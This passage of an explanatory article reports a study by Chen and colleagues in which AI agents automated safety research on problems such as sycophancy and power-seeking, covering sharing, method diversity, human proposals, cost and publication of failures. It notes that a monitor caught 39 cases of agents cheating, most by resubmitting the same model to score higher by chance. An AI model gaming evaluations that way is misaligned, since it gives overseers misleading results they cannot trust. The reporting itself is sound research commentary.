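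The record could still be distorted. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, much as a researcher might repeat a test until the result is significant. Chen and colleagues could detect this because the system had recorded every attempt.

They also tested the value of sharing by removing the forum from a run on sycophancy. The agents then closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test of the literature survey, the run that kept the survey closed 29.4%, so ordinary variation between runs may be as large as the forum's apparent benefit. The agents also shared successes on the forum, so the test can't separate the value of copying a good method from the value of avoiding a bad one.

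Sharing also didn't make the agents try very different things. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did. These repeats may still have been useful, since small changes can improve a good approach. But if five agents with a shared forum keep returning to the most prominent approach in the literature, agents at separate companies will probably do the same without knowing it.

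Chen and colleagues also assembled something close to a small inception cohort of human ideas by collecting 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems, and testing them all. On three of the seven problems, no proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The standard was strict, because a method had to improve results on every one of several tests to score above zero, and the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. Still, the results suggest that ideas experts consider worth proposing often fail, and few of those failures would normally have been published.

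Repeating an automated search costs little. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the computing time to train the models. At the rate they paid a human researcher, $960 covers about six and a half hours. A company that unknowingly repeated the search would lose far less than if its staff had spent months on it, although the losses could add up if many companies ran such searches all the time.

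Whether other groups can avoid those repeats depends on what the first group releases. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, which would let another group run its own search. To skip the methods that failed, that group would also need the agents' short papers and scores. The papers and scores already exist in a standard form, so releasing them would take very little work. The next set of agents could read them in minutes.

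Even a complete record of failed experiments would leave some doubt about which methods are dead ends. Chen and colleagues found that their chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They had no reason to run the same test on the methods they rejected, so some of those might have worked on a larger model.
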